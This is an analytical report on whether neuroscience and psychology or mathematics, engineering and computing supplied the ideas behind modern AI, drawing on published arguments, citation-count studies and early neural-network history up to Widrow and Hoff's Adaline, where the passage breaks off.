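# Which disciplines produced the ideas behind modern AI, and what that suggests about alignment research

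## The claim that brain science drove AI, and how to test it

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic and adjust that arithmetic using examples. The idea dates from the 1940s, when researchers first modelled nerve cells as logical switches. Many neuroscientists think the study of brains and behaviour gave AI its main ideas and will have to supply the next ones. Critics think the decisive ideas came from mathematics, engineering and computing, and that neuroscientists have taken more from AI than they have given it.

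Whether brain science drove AI matters to anyone deciding where to look for new ideas or what to fund. That includes alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. If the study of brains produced most of AI's working parts, they have some reason to look there too; otherwise, the case for looking there needs a different basis. "Brain and behaviour science" here means neuroscience, psychology and cognitive science, three fields that people in this dispute often treat as one.

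### The parts of a present AI system

A neural network consists of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is an adjustable offset and f might just replace negative sums with zero. The function f can't be a straight line, because then a hundred layers could do nothing that one layer could not. The network stores what it has learned in its weights. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, calls this idea a foundational tenet of neuroscience on which much of AI rests.

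Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the loss on one word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight w, it needs the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L changes as w rises. It then moves w in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing it with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to find all these slopes in one backward pass through the layers, because measuring them by nudging billions of weights one at a time would be impractical.

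The network design determines which units feed into which others and which units share weights. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. The transformer, the design behind current language models, consists mainly of attention layers. These take weighted averages over stored items, giving more weight to those that better match a query.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, which is the largest stage of training. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and has its weights adjusted to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's comparisons of outputs. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) points out that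 this process involves few time scales. Animals learn over seconds, hours and years, whereas a language model has a long, expensive pretraining and then a fast period of use in which its weights don't change.

Deep learning's units, losses, training procedures, designs and rewards have separate histories. The claim that neuroscience produced deep learning is therefore several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

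### The case for neuroscience as a driver

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) made the case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. All four worked at DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded. They begin by arguing that the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast, and that probably very few of them work. The human brain is the only existing proof that any of them does, so it makes sense to study how it works. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) return to the same premise in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*.

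Hassabis and colleagues expect neuroscience to help AI in two ways. It can inspire new methods, since a newly discovered piece of biological computation becomes a candidate for use in machines. It can also validate existing ones. If neuroscientists find that the brain runs an algorithm that engineers already have, the engineers gain a reason to keep working on it even when it performs poorly. Hassabis and colleagues treat biological realism as a guide, not a requirement. They want to learn the brain's goals and algorithms and care much less about its physical machinery. Those are, from top to bottom, the three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr proposed to analyse any such system.

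The premise is sound, but it shows only that general intelligence is possible and that there is one example to study. Only the historical record bears on whether studying that example takes less effort than working on the engineering problem directly. The amount of credit neuroscience deserves depends on how the word is defined. Hassabis and colleagues use it in the widest possible sense, including psychology, so an idea that came from watching animals learn counts as neuroscience even if nobody had studied neurons. By that definition, they credit neuroscience with the origins of deep learning and reinforcement learning, and with contributions to attention, dropout (switching off random units during training) and replaying stored experiences to a learning system.

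In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) went further and called neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. The 27 authors include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to build modern deep learning, so the claim does not come only from neuroscientists with an interest in crediting their own field. According to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, NeuroAI, the field they want to promote, has two halves: using AI to model intelligent behaviour, and using neuroscience to improve AI, which is the half the argument is about.

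Zador and colleagues concede that attention-based networks were only loosely inspired by the brain, that the neuroscience guiding AI is often decades old, and that exchange between the fields is far less common than it used to be. They see the decline as a missed opportunity, and propose funding basic research and adopting an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build dams in a way that nobody could distinguish from a real beaver's. But they use the history to support a forecast, and an exchange that had already declined by their own account supports it less well than a steady one would.

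The most recent round began in August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation held a workshop for about seventy researchers and programme managers. In the first report from it, Fellous and colleagues describe neuroscience and AI as only loosely connected so far, and present NeuroAI mainly as a promising direction. The later paper, by Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, opens with the much bolder claim that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience", and that each was a specific insight "extracted from a specific neuroscience finding".

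One of the paper's examples does not fit that description. It pairs the discovery that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward with temporal-difference learning, a method of learning to predict future reward from the difference between successive predictions. Yet the same sentence says that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had formalised that signal independently. If they worked independently of the finding, nobody extracted the method from it. The paper's case for the future is stronger, because it does not depend on this history. Zador and colleagues name three gaps that they doubt more scale will close (acting in the physical world, learning after deployment, and using energy and data efficiently), and brains handle all three.

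The stated position on transformers has also changed. At a conference in Lisbon in early 2024, Anthony Zador said that every significant advance except transformers had come from looking deeply at neuroscience (Brain Inspired, *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel*, 2024). That exception is large because present language models are built on transformers. The 2026 workshop paper instead lists the attention mechanism of transformers among the ideas that draw on a principle of the cortex. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, says that breakthroughs in neuroscience "in large part enabled" the advances in deep learning.

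Alexandre Pouget, a computational neuroscientist who had signed the 2023 paper, disagreed with Zador on the same stage. He accepted the examples but said they were forty or fifty years old, and that it would be hard to name a modern neuroscience idea that influences AI. AI's influence on neuroscience, he said, had been obvious for decades. He asked whether a funder with $100 million should spend it on neuroscience in the hope of a new wave of AI, or on paying AI researchers to help neuroscientists build theories and analyse data. So the dispute does not divide neatly by profession, or even by which paper people signed.

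### Gershman's objection

Samuel Gershman, of Harvard's psychology department, stated the critics' view most fully. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain "but ideas flowed mostly in the other direction". Gershman supports this with two historical case studies, of convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, and a general argument about what anyone can learn by looking at a brain.

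AI researchers say that they want computational principles from biology and can do without the anatomical detail. But according to this argument, an observer needs to have the concept of a principle already to recognise it in measurements, and neuroscience has mostly taken its concepts from other fields. Claude Shannon's information theory led to models of efficient coding in the senses. Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves, led to models of how the visual system handles fine and coarse patterns. Statistical mechanics, from physics, led to a family of memory models, and statistical decision theory led to models of how animals weigh evidence.

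Gershman (2021), in *Just looking*, had already discussed this at more length under the name of the "innocent eye", a phrase from the Victorian critic John Ruskin, who wanted painters to see patches of colour as if they did not know what they were looking at. The hardest case for the argument is a famous accident. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had recorded from a cell in a cat's visual cortex for hours without result, until it fired vigorously as they slid a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to the moving shadow of the slide's edge, which nobody had predicted. Gershman answers that they could hardly have discovered an edge detector without knowing about edges, and adds that "edge detector" may be the wrong description anyway, because many such cells fire less when the edge extends too far. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard later trained a network only to predict visual input,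 and it developed both the response to edges and the weaker response to long ones.

Better software does not solve this problem. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied sophisticated data analysis methods to a microprocessor and found some patterns, but not the principles by which the chip works. Other algorithms might do better, as Gershman admits, but a scientist could still tell meaningful output from garbage only by comparing it with something already understood.

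One reply is that this is rather trivial, since every experimenter starts with some ideas and the concept of an edge is hardly a theory. Gershman does not try to draw the line between neutral and theory-laden observation, but doubts that anyone could get from a catalogue of cells' responses to the principles of brain function without crossing it. A second reply, about AI directly, is that biological inspiration is naturally loose, because transferring every detail is impossible and would be a mistake. Gershman agrees, but thinks this concession considerably weakens the other side's case. If any likeness counts as inspiration, the word stops meaning much. If only some details should be transferred, somebody has to choose them, which again takes a computational framework that did not come from the data.

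I find the argument convincing against one picture of discovery, in which recordings pile up until principles fall out of them.

But it isn't enough to establish Gershman's historical conclusion. A scientist who starts with a theory can still be surprised by the data, as Hubel and Wiesel were. The theory can also come from within brain and behaviour science, since psychologists invent theories too, so whether it came from outside has to be checked case by case.

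Gershman proposes replacing inspiration with a weaker rule, which he calls convergence. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, that is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. Such agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. It is most useful as an extra benchmark when the usual ones fail to separate the candidates. Gershman warns against reducing agreement with the brain to a single score, because a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

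This is very close to the validation that Hassabis and colleagues had described, so the two sides agree on half of the 2017 programme. But the innocent-eye argument also casts doubt on convergence. If neuroscientists can find only what they already have concepts for, and their concepts now come from AI, they will tend to find in the brain whatever AI researchers built last. Paul Middlebrooks, who moderated the 2024 panel, teased the panellists that the brain had been a Boltzmann machine (an early kind of neural network) twenty years before, then a convolutional network, and was now a transformer. Jonathan Pillow, a neuroscientist at Princeton, replied that today's comparisons at least make quantitative predictions about what neurons do, unlike the old comparison with a steam engine. That is a fair answer, but a match still counts for more when neuroscientists and AI researchers reached it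 separately.

### Four grades of influence

Both camps use "inspired by" to mean very different things. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* takes a middle position: biological findings pointed AI researchers to useful constraints and motifs but did not provide a complete derivation of any method. That seems right, but many degrees of influence fall short of a complete derivation. The four grades below distinguish them. The grades and the judgments made with them are this report's own.

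| Grade | What crossed over | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed mechanism | A working part that another field had already found or stated, in recognisable form | The inventors name the source, and the details match it |
| Borrowed problem | A question or task, which AI researchers then solved by their own means | The other field posed it first, but the solution came from elsewhere |
| Loose inspiration | An analogy that encouraged someone without fixing the details | The inventors mention it, but many other designs would have fitted it as well |
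| Later resemblance | Nothing | Someone noticed the likeness only after the method existed |

The Kalman filter is a clear case of later resemblance. It estimates a changing state, such as the position and speed of a spacecraft, from noisy measurements, updating the estimate as each one arrives. Murray traces its history in *The promise of NeuroAI*, an essay that sides with Gershman. The electrical engineer Rudolf Kálmán proposed it in 1960 as an extension of an earlier filter, and NASA engineers developed it further because they needed something that could run on board during a flight around the Moon. In 1995 cognitive scientists found that it predicted how people behave when they move a hand to a target in the dark. Theorists proposed a neural circuit for it in 2007. Murray adds that there is still no conclusive evidence of such a circuit in the brain, so even the resemblance is only partly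 established.

John von Neumann's 1945 design for the digital computer is harder to grade. The Transmitter's essay on the brain's lack of exclusive rights reports that the 49-page document cites only one work, the 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as logical devices. The citation proves that von Neumann knew the paper, but not that he took a mechanism from it rather than encouragement or a convenient notation. Settling that would require comparing the two designs part by part.

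Each grade should come with a judgment of whether the idea would probably have arrived without the source. We can't test this directly, but an idea is more likely to have arrived anyway if several people found the same method independently, if a neighbouring field already had most of it, or if the problem itself left few options. On the last point, Gershman says that the strongest constraints on algorithms come from the structure of the problems that engineers have to solve. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human insight, which also suggests that many routes might have led to similar systems.

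The two judgments can differ, because an engineer might have found a borrowed mechanism within a few years anyway, while a loose analogy may matter a great deal if it kept people working on an approach that everyone else had given up. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made roughly this case on the 2024 panel, arguing that AI went badly for years while its mainstream had little to do with neuroscience, and that progress resumed when the fields reconnected. Zador agreed. If they are right, brain science deserves credit for the choice of neural networks over hand-written symbolic rules, even where it supplied few of the details that made the networks work.

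### A researcher's training and a method's source

Much of the popular case that neuroscience drove AI relies on researchers' biographies. Hassabis, for example, took a first degree in computer science and then a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and told a Stanford audience that he studied the brain partly to find inspiration for algorithms (McDowell, 2026). In the same conversation, he called present AI work an "engineering science" and said the effectiveness of transformers on language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years. We can infer from a doctorate which ideas a researcher knew, but we have to examine a method to learn which of them went into it.

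Kimberly Stachenfeld, a DeepMind researcher with a neuroscience background, takes many of the ideas for pure AI work from neuroscience. On the 2024 panel, Stachenfeld called that a weak statement, because anybody draws ideas from their own background. A lack of training in a field also doesn't show that an idea came from elsewhere. An engineer with no training in biology can take a mechanism from one physiology paper, and then the credit belongs to physiology.

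Training in neuroscience can also help AI researchers without influencing the design of their models. Pouget mentioned four people from his laboratory who were at OpenAI and doing no neuroscience there. Years of analysing noisy recordings may well have made them better at the job, and an AI company could sensibly hire neuroscientists for that reason without expecting to use ideas about the brain in its models.

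## What citation counts show about AI's sources

If AI had drawn steadily on brain and behaviour science, AI papers should cite neuroscientists and psychologists often. If the critics are right, most references should go to mathematics, engineering and computing. Several groups have counted these references by assigning each paper in a large collection to a field, usually with software that analyses titles and abstracts, and adding up the references from one field to another. This method can cover a whole discipline over decades, which no historian could do by reading, but it can't distinguish a borrowed mechanism from loose inspiration because a reference looks the same in both cases.

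### Psychology's shrinking share

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) has the citation count that covers the longest period. It uses the Microsoft Academic Graph, a very large database of papers and their citations, to follow AI's references from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers referred heavily to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most to mathematics and computer science. The surprising presence of geography and art may be due to a handful of references, since there were so few AI papers in the 1950s. A summary on a co-author's website, *Evolution of AI*, lists a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science" among the main trends.

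Most of that decline happened long before deep learning. *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, describes the chart in the article: AI's references to psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and fell steadily until 1990, while references to mathematics kept rising. The blogger concludes that AI experts who make pronouncements about human abilities no longer know much about them. A reader replied that papers on aeroplanes probably also cited ornithology less after the Wright brothers.

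The reply can support either side, because aircraft engineers would stop citing ornithologists whether they had already learned what they needed from birds or had never found birds much help. A falling share of citations is also hard to read as a direct measure of influence, since a few people from a field can be very influential while its share shrinks. Psychology's share was still falling in the 1980s, when the psychologist David Rumelhart and others did a great deal to revive neural networks.

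### Language researchers and computer science

The most detailed figures concern natural language processing, the branch of AI that language models come from. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) examined 76,745 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of that branch, along with about 3.1 million references in those papers and 1.8 million citations to them. Software from the search engine Semantic Scholar assigned each paper to one or more of 23 fields. If a cited paper belonged to two fields, each field got one citation.

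Computer science received about 54% of the references in 1990 and 83% in 2020. Over the whole period it received 81.8%, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%.

Wahle and colleagues compared language processing with the average of all 23 fields to check whether a 2.6% share is normal for psychology. Language processing papers cite psychology 5.0 percentage points less than the average field does. They cite linguistics, the obvious source of theories about language, only 6.3 points more than average, but they cite computer science 73.9 points more. Computer science papers cite their own field only 32.6 points more than average, so language researchers depend on computing more heavily than computer scientists in general do.

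To put the spread of references into one number, Wahle and colleagues propose a diversity index, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of references going to each field. It equals the chance that two references picked at random go to different fields. If every reference went to one field the index would be 0, and an even spread over many fields would bring it close to 1. The four largest shares give:

| Field | Share (p) | p² |
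|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.818 | 0.6691 |
| Linguistics | 0.076 | 0.0058 |
| Mathematics | 0.028 | 0.0008 |
| Psychology | 0.026 | 0.0007 |
| Sum of squares | | 0.6764 |
| Index (1 − sum) | | about 0.32 |

The other 19 fields share the remaining 5.2% and could change the result only in the third decimal place. Computer science contributes nearly all of the sum, so the index depends almost entirely on that one share. If computer science's share is s, the index can't exceed 1 − s², however widely the other references are spread. That maximum was about 0.71 in 1990 and 0.31 in 2020.

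The published values of the index don't quite agree. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but the main text gives 0.57 as the overall figure for references made by language papers and 0.31 for citations they receive. The pooled shares can't produce 0.57, because a share of 81.8% limits the index to at most 0.33. Averaging the index over years might produce it, since that would give the sparse early decades as much weight as the recent ones. The index clearly fell, because the shares for 1990 and 2020 imply it, but its exact levels are unreliable.

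The index also doesn't measure which outside fields researchers cite. The breakdown of references outside computer science is more informative for the dispute about brain science. Between 2000 and 2020, linguistics fell from 60.3% to 26.9% of those references, while mathematics and psychology both rose steeply. Wahle and colleagues attribute the rise of mathematics to deep learning. They think psychology rose because more language researchers build applications that deal with behaviour, emotion and well-being. If so, psychologists are supplying subject matter for the applications, and perhaps a problem to work on, but not the mechanisms inside the models.

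Up to 2000, highly cited natural language processing papers mostly drew on a wider range of fields than other papers did. The difference disappeared in the following decade, and in the 2010s the highly cited papers drew on a narrower range. Wahle and colleagues find this alarming because young researchers copy famous papers. But the same pattern would appear if the ideas that worked best in the 2010s came from inside computing.

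Wahle and colleagues cite a 2022 survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, in which most of the language researchers who responded thought their field should do more to use insights from relevant disciplines, but that the community did not care about doing so. These opinions are little evidence of where the field's methods came from. They are some evidence against the explanation that the figures are low because language researchers looked at neighbouring fields and decided there was nothing useful there.

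### A 2026 count that seems to find the opposite

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, report that AI has come to rely more on outside disciplines. They collected 106,622 papers published at 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, and divided them into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search and information retrieval. They took the references and their disciplines from OpenAlex, an open citation database.

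Li and colleagues' evidence for growing openness comes mainly from the ratio of observed to expected citations. If papers chose their references at random, the expected number of citations from subfield i to subfield j would be (Nᵢ/N) × (Nⱼ/N) × C, where Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of papers in the two subfields, N is the total number of papers and C is the total number of citations. A ratio of 1 means no preference. For general AI papers citing other general AI papers, the ratio fell from 2.0 to 0.4. They interpret such falls as a move from closed disciplines to open ones.

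That reading has two problems. Computer vision went the other way, from 4.1 to 6.2. The comparison is also among five branches of AI, so a branch can look more open when its researchers are only citing another of the five more often. Some of the change is clearly of this kind, because the ratio for vision papers citing machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3, and for language papers citing machine learning from 0.6 to 1.1.

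Li and colleagues also use a more direct measure, the Shannon entropy of each paper's references (−Σp log p), which is higher when the references spread more evenly over more disciplines. It averages about 1.9 for machine learning and about 1.5 for the other four branches, and it stayed "largely unchanged" over time. So the evidence that AI draws more on outside fields than it did in 2000 is weak. The study is more useful for identifying which outside fields AI draws on.

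Over 40% of the work cited in computer vision comes from engineering disciplines such as signal processing, computational mechanics and aerospace engineering. In machine learning, 30% of citations are to statistical disciplines, which Li and colleagues define to include statistical physics. About 20% of the literature cited in general AI and machine learning comes from engineering, including control engineering and electrical engineering. Language processing is the exception, since its main outside sources are linguistics, cognitive neuroscience, and experimental and cognitive psychology.

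Most of the apparent conflict between that last finding and the earlier study's 2.6% for psychology comes from their different denominators. Of language researchers' references outside computer science, about 42% go to linguistics, 15% to mathematics and 14% to psychology. Linguistics and psychology can dominate these outside references even though four-fifths of the branch's references go to computing. Language papers are also only 7% of the 2026 collection, so a growing preference for computing among language researchers would hardly affect the overall figures.

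The two studies also define fields differently. Wahle and colleagues treat computer science as a single field, while OpenAlex splits it into separate disciplines such as information systems and computer networks. A reference from one area of computing to another can therefore count as a citation to a different field in one study but not in the other.

Some of the work counted as engineering is probably computing. Li and colleagues report that computational mechanics accounts for over 80% of citations in web search and information retrieval, which they explain by saying that ranking algorithms depend on theory from that discipline. But computational mechanics is the study of how structures bend and fluids flow, so it is hard to believe that it contributed this much to search engines. More likely, the database files general papers on neural networks and numerical methods under that heading.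 The aerospace engineering citations in computer vision may have a similar explanation. If so, engineering's share is inflated, and the disagreement between the two studies is even smaller.

### How many of the references go to neuroscience

These counts often don't list neuroscience separately. The 23 fields that Wahle and colleagues used include biology, medicine and psychology but not neuroscience, so the classifier has to put papers about the brain under other fields. Their figures still give a rough upper limit on the combined share of neuroscience and psychology. After computer science, linguistics, mathematics, psychology and sociology, only 4.2% of references remain for the other 18 fields. Even if all of those went to neuroscience papers, which is unrealistic, neuroscience and psychology together would have 6.8%. This limit doesn't count papers on neural computation that the classifier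 put under computer science.

More recent work doesn't fill the gap. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI researchers engage with the social sciences, using psychology as its case.

The 2026 conference study does use a separate label for cognitive neuroscience. Li and colleagues name it as a main source for language processing but not for computer vision or machine learning, although neuroscientists claim the most credit for networks that recognise images and for learning from reward. The result doesn't refute their claims, since the findings they have in mind are mostly much older than 2000. But it fits Pouget's complaint on the 2024 panel that modern neuroscience has had little influence on AI.

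### Traffic in the other direction

Gershman holds that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues measured part of that flow in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023). They took papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2019, kept those with at least ten references and ten citations, and searched their titles and abstracts for AI terms. About 3% of the papers contained one (26,374 of about 856,000). The yearly share rose slowly at the end of the 1980s, levelled off around 1995 and grew very fast from 2007, reaching about 10% by the end of the period.

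Since the 1990s, these papers have drawn mainly on technical disciplines such as computer science, physics, statistics and engineering, while other neuroscientists cite biomedical research. Researchers who moved into neuroscience from technical disciplines contribute much more of this work than researchers who trained in neuroscience. Scientists who use AI have also become more isolated in the network of co-authors since 1970. Of the 188,325 scientists with at least one AI paper, only 5,400 had AI in half or more of their publications.

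The flow is therefore real and growing, but at 10% it is still modest, and some of it isn't really between fields. Fontaine and colleagues included journals such as *Neurocomputing* to avoid defining neuroscience too narrowly. One of their two sources lists that journal under both neuroscience and computer science, and the other lists it under computer science alone. When an AI researcher publishes a new network design there, it counts as AI entering neuroscience.

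The count also combines AI tools with theories of how the brain works. In a follow-up on nearly the same papers, *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) used a language model to map each paper by its title and abstract. The study found that AI had grown mostly alongside research on neurodegenerative diseases since the 1990s, and that AI methods developed in one part of neuroscience tended to stay there. Gershman's claim is about theories, and a program that looks for early signs of dementia in brain scans is valuable but isn't a theory of how the brain works, so these numbers support the claim only weakly.

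Other disciplines took up AI at the same time as psychology. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* describes a study that searched for AI phrases in papers from many fields. Between 2015 and 2019, the researchers' score for direct use of AI rose by 24% in psychology, compared with a hypothetical control, and by the same amount in physics, engineering and geology. Psychologists may have adopted deep learning for practical reasons, as geologists did, rather than because it resembles the mind.

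Frank and colleagues found that other fields, including the social sciences, do not cite AI research in proportion to its growing output. They link this to AI researchers' preference for their own conferences over journals and to the growing prominence of company research, which social scientists rarely cite. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank adds that industrial laboratories have been overtaking universities as the field's hubs.

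One older count points against Gershman. Goldstone and Leydesdorff (2006), in *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*, used citation records for 7,379 journals to see which journals *Cognitive Science* cited in 2004 and which cited it. Journals in computer science and AI cited it 429 times, nearly six times as often as it cited them (75). Computing's share of the citations to *Cognitive Science* had also grown. AI journals supplied 111 of 442 in 1988, about a quarter, and computer science and AI journals together supplied 39% in 2004.

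This is only one journal, and an unusual one, because its founders wanted psychologists and AI researchers to publish side by side. In 2005, 13% of submissions listed artificial intelligence as a keyword. Some of the 429 citations are probably AI researchers citing other AI researchers who published there. Still, the citations were counted in both directions with one method, and none of the studies described here does the same for AI and neuroscience. Comparing a share of references in AI papers with a share of keywords in neuroscience papers can't establish whether more ideas went from neuroscience to AI or from AI to neuroscience.

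### How far references measure influence

Classification errors matter more for small fields than for large ones. The Semantic Scholar classifier is right about 86% of the time. If it mislabeled 1% of the cited computer science papers as psychology, that would add 0.8 percentage points to psychology's share, nearly a third of the reported 2.6%. Errors of this size would not change the finding that computer science dominates, but they could account for a modest rise or fall in psychology's share.

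Citation databases also count individual papers inconsistently. Li and colleagues report that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex, which keeps separate records for different versions of the same work. In their table of most-cited papers, it has 21,210. These gaps make rankings of single papers unreliable, but they distort each field's share of citations less, because a reference to any version still counts as a reference to computing.

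Even a correct count gives every reference equal weight, though Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that some cited works influence a paper far more than others. An author who opens with a sentence about the visual cortex, cites Hubel and Wiesel and never returns to biology adds as much to neuroscience's total as one who copies a circuit from their diagrams. Citations like the first would make brain science look more influential than it was. Authors presumably cite statistics textbooks out of courtesy too, but less often, because the brain makes a more interesting opening.

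Between 1990 and 2020, the share of language researchers' references that went outside computer science fell from 46% to 17%, but the number of those references probably rose, while references to computer science grew much faster. Total references needed to grow only 2.7-fold for the number of outside references to hold steady, and the field almost certainly grew by much more than that.

A young field also has few papers of its own to cite. In 1980, 5% of references in language-processing papers went to other language-processing papers, compared with 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. Wahle and colleagues call this growing insularity. But their figures show that the share only reached the average for all fields in 2022, so some of the trend is a small field becoming a typical one. They reply that other fields were growing too without becoming more insular in the same way, which suggests that growth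 explains only some of the change.

The most serious omission from citation counts is ideas that have become too familiar to cite. Hardly anyone who trains a neural network today cites McCulloch and Pitts. Wahle and colleagues raise the possibility that the older language papers researchers now cite had cited the outside work, and that later authors may see no need to repeat it. Researchers who change fields can also bring ideas with them. In the 1980s, electrical engineers who took up language research brought statistical methods for processing speech. Once such methods are in common use, researchers can cite language papers for them, and those citations don't show where the methods came from.

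Citation counts are especially likely to understate AI's older sources. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 fields using samples from about 240 million papers. The average age of cited work was 9.4 years in language processing and 9.6 in machine learning, compared with 10.7 in psychology and 11.5 in mathematics. In language processing, it has fallen 12.8% from its peak, or 10.4% after adjusting for the growing number of papers. In machine learning, it has fallen 5.5%. People who defend neuroscience's influence on AI mostly point to findings at least forty years old, the kind of source that current reference lists leave out.

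Citation counts also understate a field's influence when researchers no longer cite the sources of its ideas, and this affects mathematics as well as neuroscience. Backpropagation depends on the chain rule, but nobody cites Leibniz for it. A machine-learning researcher can use linear algebra, probability theory and calculus on every page without citing a mathematician, so the 2.8% for mathematics is surely a worse underestimate than the 2.6% for psychology.

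## Artificial neurons and backpropagation

Nobody cites the sources of the oldest ideas in neural networks any more, so we have to trace those ideas through the original papers instead of citation counts. People who studied brains and minds did much of the work on the artificial neuron. Backpropagation, the method for training networks of these neurons, is an application of calculus that several people found separately, some of them while working on problems unrelated to brains.

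### The neuron as a logical device

Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician, described the first artificial neuron in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Because a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, they treated its firing at a given moment as a statement that is true or false. Their model cell fires when enough of its excitatory connections are active at once, unless an inhibitory connection is also active. With two inputs, the cell computes "A and B" if its threshold is two, and "A or B" if its threshold is one. They proved that propositional logic can describe every network without loops, and that for any logical expression of a certain kind there is a network that computes it. As an illustration, they designed a small circuit that reproduces a known illusion, in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only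 briefly.

Unlike the units of a modern network, the McCulloch-Pitts neuron has no adjustable weights. An input counts for more only if it makes several connections. One of the model's five assumptions is also that the network's structure never changes, so the network can't learn. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nervous systems learn. They argued that a fixed network can imitate a changing one, but denied that this equivalence was "a factual explanation" of learning.

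McCulloch and Pitts took the thresholds, the delays between cells and the inhibition from physiology, but not the logic. They list only three references, all works on logic. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) reports that McCulloch studied philosophy and psychology before medicine, and in 1923 was trying to invent a "psychon", the smallest possible mental event, which either happened or did not. He realised only around 1929 that neural impulses fitted this description.

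That order of events fits Gershman's argument that observers need a concept before they can find it in the brain. But McCulloch developed this concept as a psychologist trying to explain thought, so it came at least partly from within brain and behaviour science. The threshold unit counts as a borrowed mechanism because later researchers took it in recognisable form from a work of theoretical neurophysiology.

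### Hebb and the perceptron

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a way for such networks to learn in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He suggested that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change in one or both cells strengthens the connection (Canadian Association for Neuroscience, *Donald Olding Hebb*). In modern notation, the connection's weight changes by Δw = ηxy, where x and y are the two cells' activities and η sets the size of the change. Hebb's proposal was theoretical. Bialek (2024) notes in *Moving boundaries* that William James had a version of it around 1900, and that neuroscientists directly observed synapses behaving roughly this way only decades after Hebb.

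Frank Rosenblatt, also a psychologist, turned these ideas into a machine. He worked at an aeronautical laboratory with US Navy funding and published in *Psychological Review*. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) argues that the logicians' models needed unrealistically exact wiring. It describes the theories of Hebb and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had written about perception, as closer to the biology but too vague for anyone to check whether their systems would work. Rosenblatt therefore used probability theory instead of logic.

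In the perceptron, points on an artificial retina connect at random to a layer of association units, which feed into response units. The response units compete until only one stays active. Each association unit has a "value" that sets how strongly it drives its response. In the simplest version, a unit gains value whenever it is active, so the same picture becomes more likely to produce the same response again. Similar pictures activate overlapping sets of units, so they also become more likely to produce that response.

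Much of this comes directly from theories of the brain, including the random wiring at birth and the connections that change with use. Current networks also start from random weights, but they do so because units with identical weights would all learn the same thing. Current training also depends on measuring how far the output is from the right answer, which none of the 1958 learning rules does. Rosenblatt's error-correcting rule followed in 1960, and two electrical engineers published their own the same year.

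### The same unit from electrical engineering

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff worked in a solid-state electronics laboratory at Stanford. Their paper *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960) described the Adaline, a machine about the size of a lunch pail. The operator set a crude pattern on a four-by-four array of switches, each counting as +1 or −1. The machine multiplied each input by an adjustable gain and added the results to a seventeenth gain, which set the threshold.

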